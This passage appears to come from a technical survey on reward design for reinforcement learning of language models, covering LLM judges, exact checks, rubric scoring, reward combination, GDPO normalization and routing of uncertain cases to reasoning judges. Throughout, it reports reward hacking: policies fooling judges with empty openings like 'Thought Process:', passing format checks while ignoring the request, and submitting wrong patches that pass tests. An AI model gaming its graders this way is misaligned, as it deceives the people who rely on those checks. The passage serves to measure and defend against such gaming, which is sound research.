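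More training made a reasoning judge more accurate, but not always better at training a policy. One judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps of reinforcement learning and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

Raychev's results conflict with Liu's less than they seem to. Raychev's reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone, and such judges also led to reward hacking in Liu's experiments. In both studies, the successful judges also matched the gold judge in whether they reasoned first or answered directly. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their direct judges may simply have shared the gold judge's preferences. When they had a larger Qwen model compare the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from the direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference.

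In one setting, 94% of the top-rated stories from a model trained with a direct judge began with the same line. The ratings didn't reflect this repetition because a judge that sees only one or two stories at a time can't detect it.

Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter direct judge peaked at 1,719 Elo points, just below the 1,736 reached by an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge. A team with spare memory could therefore try a larger direct judge before trying long reasoning.

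Other work favors judges that write out their evaluations, though sometimes by small margins. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that reward models were more accurate than such judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but that the judges improved much more when scaled to 32 billion. *SHE* (2025) compared both as extra rewards for a model that assesses the relevance of shopping search results. The final score was 77.04 with neither, 77.31 with a reward model and 77.66 with a judge. These differences are close to what chance could produce on a test of 13,000 examples.

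NVIDIA chose a reasoning judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, arguing that such judges generalize better than reward models and are hacked less. As a side effect, the policy's responses grew rapidly during training, mostly in its own reasoning, which was not part of the judge's input. To correct this, NVIDIA added a bonus for rollouts that were shorter than others in their group, and an extra bonus for the shortest ones if their quality was among the best. This reduced verbosity by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

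Judges may eventually not need to write out their reasoning. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) compresses a written evaluation into a short series of internal vectors, and the judge uses these to predict the better answer without writing anything. It was competitive in accuracy with similar judges that write out their reasoning, and much faster. The test measured accuracy on preference data, which Liu's and Raychev's experiments show is an unreliable guide to what happens in training.

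### Testing a judge with an exact check

Gaming is easier to detect on tasks where a program can check the answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school mathematics, with rewards from judges that classified solutions as correct or incorrect without reasoning or seeing the reference answer. When a 3-billion-parameter judge rewarded a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the judge's acceptance rate on test answers rose from 57% to 91% over training, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

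A 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points of accuracy when it was rewarded directly for correct answers, so it could have improved with a better reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the direct reward. Larger judges were harder to fool within a model family, but size predicted this poorly across families. Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters lost between 37% and 85% of their initial ability to reject wrong answers.

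A developer can run such a check throughout training. *SeekJudge* (2026) did this for agents that operate a computer, judging every rollout during training with both the learned scorer and a rule-based test of whether the agent had completed the task. The table shows how much the pass rates rose over 75 steps with each of three scorers.

| Scorer used for training | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the rule-based pass rate |
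|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |

The training run that used CUAJudge was by far the most successful according to CUAJudge's own verdicts, but its agents improved only about half as much on the rule-based test as those trained with SeekJudge.

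## Joining exact checks, rubrics and judges in one reward

A pipeline that uses an exact check to monitor a judge can also put both into the reward, so that each catches some of what the other misses. Averaging suits reward models that all estimate the same thing. But a word-count check and a judge of overall quality measure different things, so a developer has to decide whether a high score on one can make up for a failure on the other.

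### Sum, product, gate and veto

Let $c$ be the result of an exact check (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and $j$ a judge's score between 0 and 1. Three formulas can join them:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{w_c\,c + w_j\,j}{w_c + w_j}, \qquad R_{\text{product}} = c\,j, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c = 1 \text{ and } j \ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weights $w_c$ and $w_j$ set each scorer's influence, and $t$ is the lowest passing judge score. In a veto, one scorer decides which answers pass, then another checks only those answers and can cancel their reward.

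The table applies the formulas to three invented answers, with $t = 0.5$.

| Answer | Check | Judge | Sum, equal weights | Sum, judge counts double | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | Fail | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Pass | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1 |

When the scores are summed, an answer that fails the check gets a higher reward than one that passes if the judge scores the failing answer higher by more than $w_c/w_j$, as B beats A when the judge counts double. Each scorer's mistakes affect the reward in proportion to its weight, but a single mistake rarely ruins a good answer's reward.

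When scores are multiplied, a failed check makes the reward zero however high the judge's score, so one mistaken rejection removes the whole reward. Graded scores also shrink when multiplied, and an answer with 0.9 on each of five aspects earns only 0.59. A gate is just as sensitive to a mistaken rejection, and it ignores differences in judge score between answers on the same side of the threshold. A veto gives the same rewards as a gate when both scorers return pass or fail, but it needs fewer calls because the second scorer runs only on answers that passed the first. The second scorer's instructions can also focus on one problem, such as cheating.

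A stricter verifier accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. One study measured the error rates of a rule-based checker and a language model verifier on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The last two rows below are calculated from those rates, assuming the two verifiers' errors are independent.

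| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Both must accept | 0% | 24.9% |
| Either may accept | 33.6% | 1.7% |

Requiring both the rule and the model to accept an answer is a poor choice here, because the rule accepted no wrong answers and the model can only add rejections of correct ones. Requiring both is useful when each scorer accepts bad answers that the other would catch, for example when code checks an answer's form and a judge checks its substance.

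### Rubrics and code checks written once per prompt

Weng and colleagues use a sum. The rubric score $s_r$ is the weighted average of the judge's marks on the criteria for the prompt. The global score $s_g$ is the judge's overall grade out of 10, divided by 10. The code score $s_c$ is the share of exact checks that the answer passes. With $n$ as the number of checks for the prompt, the reward is

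$$R = \begin{cases}\dfrac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2+\alpha} & \text{if } n > 0\\[2ex] \dfrac{s_r + \alpha s_g}{1+\alpha} & \text{if } n = 0\end{cases}$$

The pipeline writes both the rubric and the code checks before training, using only the prompt. A small model labels the type of task, and GPT-5 writes a rubric suited to it. Another model extracts the requirements that code can test, such as a word count, a required phrase or an opening word, and turns each into a short Python program. The pipeline runs every program once on a test input, regenerates broken ones up to three times and discards any that still fail. For about 5,000 instruction-following prompts, this produced 8,887 requirements, or 1.78 per prompt. All rollouts for a prompt share the same criteria, so the judge can't apply different standards to them.

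Weng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in ranking tests. During training, they lower it steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, because rollouts for the same prompt become more alike in overall quality and the global score separates them less well. For a prompt with checks, the rubric and the code therefore each start with a third of the weight and end with half.

The table gives scores on RewardBench 2 for two judges, each with different parts of the reward.

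| Parts of the reward | Qwen3-30B-A3B, overall | Qwen3-30B-A3B, precise instructions | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 66.3 | 34.4 | 80.0 |
| Global and code | 68.3 | 46.6 | 80.7 |
| Rubric | 72.2 | 41.7 | 77.0 |
| Rubric and code | 73.8 | 51.8 | 77.8 |
| Rubric and global | 76.5 | 44.2 | 84.7 |
| All three | 78.1 | 53.8 | 85.1 |

The weaker judge ranked answers better with a rubric than with a single overall grade, but the stronger judge did not. Combining the rubric with the overall grade helped both judges, which suggests that the two methods fail on different answers. Code checks helped little overall but a lot on precise instructions, where they raised the weaker judge's score from 44.2 to 53.8.

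Adding code to the reward helped more in training than adding the global score, the reverse of their order in ranking. In the comparison of scorers on a 7-billion-parameter policy described earlier, training with the rubric alone raised the average score on IFEval, the similar but harder IFBench, and WritingBench from 40.3 to 47.2. Adding the global score brought the average to 47.8, and adding code as well brought it to 49.9. The global score therefore added only 0.6 points in training, compared with 7.7 in ranking, while code added 2.1, compared with 0.4 in ranking. Two of the three benchmarks test explicit requirements, which favors code, so its gain in training could be smaller on other benchmarks.

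To see why the checks helped, Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with 16 fixed answers each and scored each group of answers ten times, with and without code.

| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked answer passed every check | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| Answer that passed fewer checks ranked above one that passed more | 14.8% | 3.1% |
| Answer's advantage changed sign between scorings | 18.6% | 11.8% |

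Some of the improvement in the first two rows is to be expected, because the same checks supply the reward and measure the result. The last row is more informative about training. Without code checks, noise in the judge's verdicts often determined whether an update reinforced or suppressed an answer. An exact check returns the same result every time, so adding it makes the total reward more stable. This would be true even if the check tested something unimportant, so the last row is evidence that the reward is more stable, but not necessarily that it is more accurate.

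Even with code, the top-ranked answer failed a check in 30.5% of the scorings. In some of those groups, no answer may have passed every check, while in others a failed answer may have won because the scores were added together. At $\alpha = 1$, an answer that fails a prompt's only check still outranks one that passes if its combined rubric and global scores are more than 1 higher.

Summing the rewards also reduces the effect of mistakes in the rubric. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 as the rubric writer with an open model, the stronger judge's ranking score fell by 2.0 points with the rubric alone but by only 0.6 with the joint reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge also alters the trained policy, even when the rubric stays fixed.

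### Choosing the weights in a sum

Equal weights treat a reliable criterion and an unreliable one alike. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, looked for a way to tell them apart without extra labels. A language model rated answers against ten safety rules, and the researchers measured the entropy $H_k$ of each rule's ratings, which is high when a rule gives every possible rating about equally often. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the answer people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.84 to −0.96 across the datasets. *ENCORE* therefore sets the weights to

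$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_{i} e^{-H_i/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2$$

Two rules with entropies of 1 and 2 get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Weighting rules by entropy beat equal weights on the safety tasks of RewardBench.

However, a rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy, so the method gives it the largest weight even though it can't separate any two answers. Li and colleagues tested ten rules that GPT-4 had helped select as the most important of a hundred, so such useless rules were probably rare. A pipeline that generates its own criteria would have to remove them before weighting the rest.

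### Gates and all-or-nothing rubrics in Beam

Reflection used stricter rules for much of Beam's training, although it multiplied the preference reward by its penalties for needless and withheld content. One set of tasks combined a real user's request with an explicit constraint, such as a length limit or a required format. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it passed a Python check of the constraint and a judge found that it genuinely addressed the request, and 0 otherwise. Training with only the Python check had taught the policy to sidestep the request. For example, a policy asked for a travel plan without commas can pass the check by writing one irrelevant word.

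Other tasks had many requirements that only a judge could assess, averaging 21.8 criteria per prompt. An answer earned a reward of 1 only if it met every criterion. Reflection also tried averaging the criteria, and mixing partial credit with the all-or-nothing reward, but the policy then completed fewer tasks in full. This is probably because an average gives almost as much reward for meeting 21 of 22 criteria as for meeting all of them, so fixing the last fault adds little.

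The price of this rule is that it multiplies the judge's errors. If each of 22 verdicts is independently right 98% of the time, a perfect answer passes with probability

$$0.98^{22} \approx 0.64$$

In a group of 16 perfect answers, about 10 would pass and 6 would fail. The advantages would be +0.77 for the passes and −1.29 for the failures, so training would make the 6 failed answers less likely, even though they are perfect. Each verdict would have to be right about 99.8% of the time for perfect answers to pass 95% of the time.

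In return, few flawed answers pass. An answer that misses one criterion passes only if the judge errs on that criterion and no other, which happens about 1.3% of the time. A perfect answer is 49 times as likely to earn the reward. Over many prompts, wrongly failing perfect answers slows training more than it misdirects it.

Real verdicts are not independent, because one judge gives all of them. If the judge's errors cluster on a few confusing answers, more than 64% of perfect answers pass. If they cluster on one badly worded criterion, every rollout for that prompt may fail, and the policy would then learn nothing from that prompt.

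The rule also requires an already strong policy. With a perfect judge, a policy that meets each criterion 90% of the time would meet all 22 about 10% of the time, so roughly four in five groups would contain at least one success. At 80% per criterion, only about one in nine groups would.

Reflection used a softer rule for professional work, such as writing reports and building spreadsheets. A judge that could open files and check calculations scored each weighted criterion, and the answer earned a reward of 1 if the total reached a threshold. Allowing a few misses changes the error rates a lot. If 20 of 22 equally weighted criteria were enough, the judge above would pass a perfect answer about 99% of the time, but would also pass an answer missing two criteria about 68% of the time.

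### Vetoes on answers that have already passed

Test suites can accept broken code. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, an attacker that could keep revising its attempts found patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. For Beam's software tasks, a judge therefore examined the code and tests whenever a solution passed, and solutions it classified as successful hacks received no reward. Another judge checked professional work for shortcuts, such as claims with invented sources or attempts to influence the grader, and cancelled the rubric credit when it found them.

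A judge's veto can be worthwhile even if many of the answers it cancels are legitimate. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 passing solutions are hacks, and the judge flags 90% of the hacks and 5% of the legitimate solutions. It then cancels 9 hacks and about 50 legitimate solutions. The legitimate solutions lose some credit, but without the veto, training would have reinforced the hacks until they became common, and then most of the solutions the same judge flagged would be hacks. The veto's main weakness is that the policy can learn hacks the judge doesn't recognize. Reflection also reviewed completed attempts for new hacks, then repaired or removed the tasks that allowed them.

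### Normalizing each reward before adding them

A pipeline that combines several rewards normally sums them first and then computes the advantages within each group of rollouts. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this order loses information. For example, if a group has two rollouts scored on two pass-or-fail checks, and one rollout fails both, the sums are 0 and 1 when the other passes one check, and 0 and 2 when it passes both. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and +1 in either case, so the better rollout gets the same advantage whether it passes one check or two.

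The method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), applies the usual advantage formula to each reward $k$ separately, which gives $A_{i,k}$ for rollout $i$, and then adds the results with weights $w_k$:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{i,k}$$

The group with sums of 0 and 1 still gets −1 and +1, but the group with 0 and 2 now gets −2 and +2. (The *GDPO* paper gives ±0.71 and ±1.41 for these groups because it uses the sample standard deviation.) The training code then rescales the advantages in the batch to a common mean and spread, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

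In larger groups, normalizing each reward separately also favors the rarer success. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts have the right format and 2 are correct. A correct rollout in the wrong format and a wrong rollout in the right format both have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them equal advantages. GDPO gives the correct one +0.91 and the wrong one +0.20 before rescaling, because fewer rollouts in the group were correct than had the right format.

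The method in *GDPO* doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. *GDPO* says the method finds a signal that GRPO misses in a group of three responses where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. But with equal weights, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so they still add up to zero for each response.

Separate normalization can also magnify a verifier's mistakes. If a check wrongly rejects one rollout in a group of 16 and passes the rest, that rollout's advantage for this reward is −3.87.

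GDPO outperformed GRPO in the experiments, mostly by modest margins. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% of outputs were in the right format with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. Later projects used GDPO for quite different tasks, including rewriting prompts for image generators in *APE* (2026) and training a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

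Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes sums of 1 and 2, but in the tool-calling experiment the model then produced no correctly formatted outputs. Weng and colleagues also leave out the division, and a test run improved faster without it. The scale of the rewards may explain the difference. Weng's scores all run from 0 to 1, while the tool-calling reward ran from −3 to 3 for correctness and from 0 to 1 for format. Without the division, differences in format had little influence on the update.

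### When weights fail and a gate works

Weights often fail to set priorities when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a smaller one on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The smaller model learned to be brief within about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell at first. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the larger model exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made it do so clearly more often.

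Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The model began with 55.4% accuracy and exceeded the limit on 85.6% of its answers.

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
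| Only for short, correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the gate ended above the starting accuracy. With the gate, long answers also became steadily more common as the weight decreased.

Qian and colleagues built the adaptive weights for their judge on GDPO. Their code raises the weight of a lagging reward quickly and lowers the weight of a satisfied one slowly.

### Correct answers rejected, wrong answers accepted

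All of these designs depend on the verifier being right. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, often because of notation. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers accept 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58% in general science. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Settings also affect acceptance rates, which ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% when four configurations of common mathematics checkers graded the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers.

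Model-based verifiers more often err by accepting wrong answers, and some accept answers with no content. In one study in the survey, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" as correct answers 80.6% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B did so 66.8% of the time. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

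The effect on training depends on whether the policy can learn to cause the error. If errors are random, the useful part of the reward shrinks by a factor of

$$J = 1 - (\text{share of wrong answers accepted}) - (\text{share of correct answers rejected})$$

and learning slows in proportion. One model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. In a different experiment, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

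$J$ also helps to decide when a model should back up a rule. For the MATH-500 verifiers compared earlier, the rule alone is best, with a $J$ of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for the model alone, 0.75 if both must accept and 0.65 if either can accept alone. Letting this model override the rule's rejections would raise $J$ only if the rule missed more than about 40% of correct answers, as it often does in general science but not in mathematics. This calculation assumes that the policy doesn't learn to exploit the model, which it may well do.

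A backup verifier trained for the purpose can do better. TinyV, one of the methods in the survey, runs a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier only when the rule rejects an answer. It improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Another verifier, xVerify, improved the policy by only 0.8 points, although it was far more accurate than the rule it replaced.

Reflection added a length limit to this arrangement for Beam's web-search tasks. An exact match with the reference answer earned 1. Any other answer earned 0 if it was longer than both 150 characters and 4.5 times the length of the reference. A judge decided the rest. The limit stopped the policy from listing several possible answers to raise the chance that the judge would accept one.

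For mathematics, Reflection extended the checker to recognize more notations, such as "sqrt(13)" without the usual formatting code, and fixed a fault that had made it accept wrong answers. It also rewrote science questions whose correct answer could take several forms so that they specified the units and precision. Judges had been inconsistent, for example, about accepting 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s when the reference was 3.5 m/s.

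### Ranking answers that the verifier treats as equal

A pass-or-fail verifier gives no signal when all the rollouts in a group pass or all fail. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to provide a signal in these cases. They first compared possible scorers on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check automatically.

| Scorer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
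|---|---|---|
| Rule, strictest version | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Rule, best version | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The trained verifier rejected half of the correct answers, so model-based verifiers don't always lean toward accepting. No threshold made the reward model as reliable as the best rule, and simply blending its scores with the rule's verdicts made training unstable.

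The method they developed, HERO, instead confines the reward model to a narrow range on each side of the rule's verdict. Let $u$ be an answer's reward-model score, rescaled so that the lowest score among the answers with the same verdict is 0 and the highest is 1. The reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the rule rejects the answer}\\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the rule accepts it}\end{cases}$$

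With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, rejected answers score between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted answers between 0.9 and 1.1. No rejected answer can outrank an accepted one as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. A correct answer that the rule wrongly rejects ranks below every accepted answer, but it can rank above the rejected answers that are wrong.

On hard-to-check problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 when trained with HERO, compared with 57.1 when trained with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Some of this gain probably comes from making up for the rule's false rejections, so a better rule might achieve part of the gain without a reward model.

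The narrow ranges also offer less protection than they appear to. If the rule rejects all 16 rollouts, as happens on the hardest prompts, their rewards differ by at most 0.2, but dividing by the group's standard deviation scales those differences up to the usual size. The reward model alone then determines what the policy learns from that group, and the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. Leaving out the division, as Weng and colleagues do, would keep these updates small.

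## Sending only uncertain cases to the slower judge

TinyV saves time by running its verifier only on answers that the rule has rejected. A pipeline can limit its use of a reasoning judge in a similar way, by scoring everything with a reward model and sending the judge only the cases that the reward model is likely to get wrong. Researchers call this routing. Those cases are hard to identify because a reward model gives every answer a score, even when the score is unreliable.

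### How the router works

Xu and colleagues built their router around a pairwise reward model, which reads a prompt with two answers and predicts how far the first is ahead. They fine-tuned it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 human comparisons. Its last layer turns each pair into a list of 4,096 features, $\phi$, and computes a raw lead $g$ as a weighted sum of them. After training, one more pass through the data builds a matrix $\Sigma$ that reflects which combinations of features the training pairs covered. For a new pair, the model computes an uncertainty $u$ and an adjusted lead $p$:

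$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}, \qquad p = \frac{g}{u}, \qquad \lambda = 10$$

The term $\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$ is close to zero when the training data contained many similar pairs and grows when it contained few. The uncertainty $u$ therefore starts at 1 and rises as pairs become less familiar. At $u = 1.35$, a raw lead of 1.0 shrinks to 0.74. This layer needs no second model, and adding it lowered accuracy by less than one point on both benchmarks below.

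If $u$ is at or below a threshold, the pipeline uses $p$. Above the threshold, it sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons about both answers and declares a winner or a tie. The training code converts that verdict into a lead of 2, −2 or 0. Writing $\tilde p_{ij}$ for the lead of rollout $i$ over rollout $j$ from whichever source supplied it, the advantage in a group of $K$ rollouts is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \tilde p_{ij}$$

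Suppose the reward model scores one rollout above the other three in its group by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Its advantage is the mean of these leads, 0.6. If the pair with the 0.8 lead is unfamiliar and DeepSeek-R1 ranks the other answer higher, the 0.8 becomes −2 and the advantage falls to −0.33. A single verdict can make training discourage a rollout it would otherwise have reinforced, so this scheme relies heavily on the judge being right about the pairs it receives.

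A reward model can be uncertain because it was trained on few similar pairs, or because people disagree about which response is better, as they might about two equally good poems. Only the first kind of uncertainty justifies a call to the judge, since more data or a judge with broader knowledge could resolve it. When people disagree, $g$ is near zero however much data the model is trained on, and a stronger judge only adds one more judgment. Xu and colleagues route on $u$ alone, so a close but familiar comparison stays with the reward model.

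### Accuracy and time compared with random routing

Sending any pairs to a better judge should raise accuracy, so a fair test compares routing by uncertainty with routing the same number of pairs at random. Xu and colleagues ran both methods on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

| Benchmark | Pairs judged | Accuracy, uncertain pairs routed | Accuracy, random pairs routed | Time, uncertain / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
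| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 / 208 s |
| RewardBench | 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 / 361 s |
| RewardBench | 42% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 / 541 s |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 / 1,093 s |
| RM-Bench | 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 / 1,979 s |
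| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 / 2,615 s |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain quarter of the pairs to the judge gave about two thirds of the improvement from sending all of them. On RM-Bench, the same share of the improvement required judging 44% of the pairs. Most of the gain on RM-Bench came from mathematics, where accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5%, and code, where it rose from 54.2% to 78.3%. The reward model alone was only a little better than chance on both.

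Uncertain pairs take longer to judge than random ones. In the 24% row, the 719 uncertain pairs added 433 seconds, while 719 random pairs added 254. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, and harder comparisons presumably need more of it. Comparing the two methods by number of calls therefore overstates the router's advantage. The router still scores higher for about the same judging time, since 540 seconds spent judging uncertain pairs gave 90.6% on RewardBench and 541 seconds spent on random pairs gave 89.1%. These timings depend on the setup, in which four graphics processors ran the reward model and a remote service accepted 200 judge requests a minute.

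### A smaller gain in the trained policy

Xu and colleagues then used the router to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts with four rollouts each, or about 117,000 pairs. They tested the models on an early version of Arena-Hard, against an old GPT-4 model. The starting policy won 24.5% of comparisons. Training with the reward model alone raised this to 28.1%, and training with the router, which sent 18% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1, raised it to 29.8%. Sending about as many randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 28.5%.

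These win rates have confidence intervals of roughly two points either way. All three trained policies clearly beat the starting policy, but their intervals overlap with one another. Routing a random 6% of the pairs scored 26.5%, below no routing, which is more likely to be noise than harm done by a better judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a similar benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate was 25.4% without routing, 26.5% with it and 26.0% with random routing. The direction of the effect is consistent, but the experiment can't establish its size.

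The gain likely shrank for a few reasons. A threshold of 1.35 sent 24% of RewardBench pairs to the judge but under 7% of the pairs in training, so the reward model was much less uncertain about the policy's answers than about the benchmark's. Training was also short, at one pass through the prompts and about 76 batches, which left little time for the reward hacking that a judge might prevent. And no policy was trained on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts for every pair, so nobody knows how much the judge could have helped.

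The time saved is easier to estimate. At 200 requests a minute, judging every pair in this run would take nearly ten hours, and judging 18% takes under two. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training so that requests stay within the service's limit. That would keep the run on schedule, but if the policy drifts toward unfamiliar answers, more pairs become uncertain and the threshold rises to compensate. The pipeline then relies more on the reward model just as its scores are getting worse.

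### When routing pays

Let $c_{\text{fast}}$ be the cost of scoring one case with the fast model, $c_{\text{judge}}$ the average cost of judging one, $f$ the share routed, and $h$ the cost of judging a routed case relative to the average. The cost per case is

$$C = c_{\text{fast}} + f\,h\,c_{\text{judge}}$$

In the RewardBench test, 24% of the pairs were routed and $h$ was about 1.8, so those pairs took 43% of the judging time.

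The gain in accuracy is also a product:

$$\text{gain} = f \times \big(\text{fast model's error rate} - \text{judge's error rate}\big)$$

with both error rates measured on the routed cases. Random routing has the same formula with error rates measured on all cases. Routing by uncertainty is therefore better only if the fast model's lead or deficit against the judge is worse where it is uncertain. On RewardBench, the judge was about 14 points more accurate than the reward model on the most uncertain 24% of pairs and about 2 points more accurate on the rest. On RM-Bench, with 44% routed, the differences were about 31 and 11 points. (These are estimates, because both benchmarks give equal weight to categories of different sizes.) A team could stop at 24% on RewardBench with few regrets, but on RM-Bench the judge would still have corrected many of the pairs it never saw.

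Uncertainty is only a proxy for this difference in error rates, and a router can learn to predict the difference directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) for Qwen3 judges that can answer with or without reasoning. They ran both modes on about 40,000 labeled pairs and recorded which verdicts were right and how many tokens each took. They then trained a small network to choose the mode from the text of the pair, so as to maximize correct verdicts while keeping average token use within a budget.

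Unlike routing by uncertainty, this approach accounts for cases where reasoning makes the verdict worse. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning helped most in mathematics and code. It did little for safety and factual knowledge, where it sometimes lowered accuracy by bringing in irrelevant considerations. On data like that used to train the router, routing matched or beat reasoning on every case at about half the cost. Larger budgets soon stopped improving accuracy. In one test with the 4-billion-parameter judge, accuracy was 85.5% with a budget of twice the cost of judging without reasoning, and 86.7% with budgets of three and four times that cost.

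The router also has to work on new data, where reasoning may use far more tokens than it did in training. Reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as a direct verdict on one set of safety prompts and 11.2 times as many on a set of general prompts. A router trained on data like the first set can therefore exceed its token budget on data like the second. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by training for the worst mixture of cases within a fixed KL divergence of the training data, which gives extra weight to pairs where reasoning uses many tokens and to pairs the router gets wrong. When they trained on the safety prompts and tested on data where reasoning used more tokens, the version that gave extra weight to token-heavy pairs stayed within budget but was less accurate than the version without this protection. They tested this on fixed datasets. A policy in training shifts the data at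 every update, so the protection would matter more there and may also need to be stronger.

### Escalating when a judge's scores vary

A pipeline can estimate how uncertain a cheap judge is by having it score each answer several times and measuring how much the scores vary. Lail and Markham tried this with GPT-5.4 mini as the cheap judge and the full GPT-5.4 as the expensive one. If the eight mini scores for an answer varied by more than a threshold, they used the average of eight full-model scores instead. Mini scoring cost 1.2 times their baseline and full-model scoring cost 5.0 times, so escalating a quarter of the answers would cost $1.2 + 0.25 \times 5.0 = 2.45$ times the baseline. Escalating more than about three quarters would cost more than using the full model for everything.

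They don't recommend the method. They found what they call a dead zone between escalating almost nothing and escalating almost everything, where spending more barely changes which of four answers wins. Replacing one answer's score has no effect unless it changes the ranking, and the new score comes from a judge that may be stricter or more lenient than the one that scored the other answers. A variant that used the mini model's scores to decide how many full-model calls each answer needed reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while eight calls to the mini model alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times.

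One problem with escalating uncertain cases is that variation in the scores barely predicts error, as the panel experiments showed. The two judges' scores also tend to vary on the same answers, with a correlation of 0.42 between their spreads, so escalation often sends a hard case to a judge that also scores it inconsistently. GRPO depends on relative scores, as this test does, which suggests escalating whole groups, or pairs as Xu and colleagues do, so that the same judge scores all the answers being compared.

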